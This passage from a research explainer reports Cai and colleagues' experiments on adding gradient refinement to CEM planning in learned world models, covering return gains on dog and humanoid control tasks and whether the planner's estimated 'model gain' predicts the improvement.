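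In that group, gradient refinement raised the return by 67.8 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 31.9 to 103.6. For the other 42 models, the average change was 0.2 points, with an interval from −2.9 to 3.4. Over all 52, that works out at about 13 points. Individual models varied a lot:

| Model | Numbers in the plan | Model gain | Return with extra samples | Change with gradients (standard error) |
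|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog Run, seed 2 | 114 | 0.58 | 599 | +163 (18) |
| Dog Run, seed 3 | 114 | 0.57 | 830 | +35 (10) |
| Humanoid Run, seed 1 | 63 | 0.52 | 490 | +126 (35) |
| Fish Swim, seed 1 | 15 | 0.14 | 822 | +0.5 (2.7) |
| Dog Stand, seed 1 | 114 | 0.04 | 929 | −14 (11) |
| Hopper Hop, seed 3 | 12 | 0.04 | 456 | −41 (24) |
| Acrobot, seed 1 | 3 | 0.0001 | 636 | 0.0 (0.0) |

Some of the 67.8-point gain comes from tuning. The average gain was 44.9 points when the gradient planner had to use the initial sampling spread chosen for plain CEM. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, refinement scored 107 points below extra sampling with that spread, but 60 points above it with the spread chosen for refinement. However, seven of the ten models did best with the largest gradient step tested, so larger steps might have increased the gain.

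Equal planning units also don't mean equal time. An unbatched decision took 41 milliseconds with gradients and 8 without them, so a sampler could score several times as many candidates in the time a decision with gradients takes. Cai and colleagues didn't test whether the extra candidates would close the gap.

### Can the model's own estimate predict the benefit?

If model gain predicted the real improvement, an engineer could decide whether to use gradients without running the agent. Cai and colleagues fixed their predictions before testing this on 24 new models, and the predictions failed. The rank correlation between model gain and the change in return was 0.16 (p = 0.45), down from 0.82 in the first 28 models.

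One reason may be that most of the new models had almost no model gain and almost no change in return, so their order is mostly noise. A cruder rule did slightly better. It predicted that the return would rise by more than 10 points if model gain exceeded 0.1, and it was right for 22 of the 24 models. Always predicting no such rise would have been right for 20. One of the rule's two mistakes was the standing humanoid, which still had the unsuitable sampling spread at that stage.

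Over all 52 models, with both planners tuned, the correlation was 0.51. This analysis reuses models whose results had suggested the idea, so it isn't independent confirmation. The correlation may also mostly reflect how dogs and humanoids differ from the other bodies. Nine of the ten models with high model gain control a dog or a humanoid, and these bodies also have the most action dimensions. The correlation was 0.24 after Cai and colleagues controlled for the number of dimensions, and 0.23 after they controlled for the type of task. Within the dog and humanoid models it was 0.37, which is not significant with ten models.

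The experiment therefore doesn't show whether gradients help because a plan has many numbers or because of something else about dogs and humanoids, such as how hard they are to balance. Dog Stand has as many action dimensions as Dog Run but a small model gain and no improvement. But its return was already 929, so it had little room to improve.

### When lower search error improves control

Model gain is a lower bound on the search error that CEM leaves, since a better plan may exist that neither planner found. On pendulum and Acrobot tasks, where a plan has only three numbers, model gain is practically zero. About a thousand samples near the policy's proposal are evidently enough for these tasks, so a better local optimizer would not help.

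CEM leaves more room for improvement on the dog and humanoid tasks. The model gain of 0.58 on Dog Run is still small. A return of 600 over 500 decisions corresponds to a discounted value of roughly 120 at any moment, so by the model's estimate the plan is about half a percent worse than it could be. But the agent plans 500 times per episode, and small improvements in balance or speed carry over to later decisions.

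Whether a learned policy or sampling adds anything to gradients depends on how well the model ranks candidate plans. The two Dog Run models in the table had almost the same model gain, but return rose by 163 points with one and 35 with the other. The second started from a higher return, which may explain part of the difference. For Fish Swim and most of the other 42 models, a lower predicted cost made no noticeable difference to the return. Ranking also mattered in an earlier part of the same study, where correcting CEM's first elite set with real costs improved the final plan in all 12 cases.

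A better candidate also doesn't always lead to a better decision. Cai and colleagues executed refined candidates in the simulator and compared them with candidates improved by random trial steps of the same length. The gradient candidates were better on all three tasks tested, by the widest margin on Hopper Hop. To evaluate the action the agent actually took, they followed it with ten more replanned decisions. By this estimate, the action was better than with plain sampling for the humanoid and the dog, but not for the hopper. Replanning may hide the difference for the hopper, since the agent discards all but the first action of each plan.

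A gradient step can lower the return that the model itself predicts. With a step size of 0.02, one step raised the humanoid candidates' predicted return by 0.40 on average. With a step size of 0.05, the step overshot and lowered it by 0.13. A worse result after a gradient step therefore does not prove that the planner exploited a model error.

The gradient steps can come after CEM's rounds instead of within them. Cai and colleagues also tried a version that samples first and refines the best plans only at the end, using the same number of units. On the dog, it chose better actions than the version that refines in every round, and on the humanoid the two were about equal. CEM-GD uses this order, which is simpler to add to an existing sampler.

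The evidence is more limited for JEPA planners without a value estimate. Their plans often have dozens of numbers, as the humanoid's do, so CEM could leave noticeable search error there too. But when Feng and colleagues refined CEM plans on TwoRoom and Push-T, success rose by less than three percentage points. Either CEM had already found nearly the best plan in the region they searched, or the model's score was too inaccurate for a better score to raise success much.
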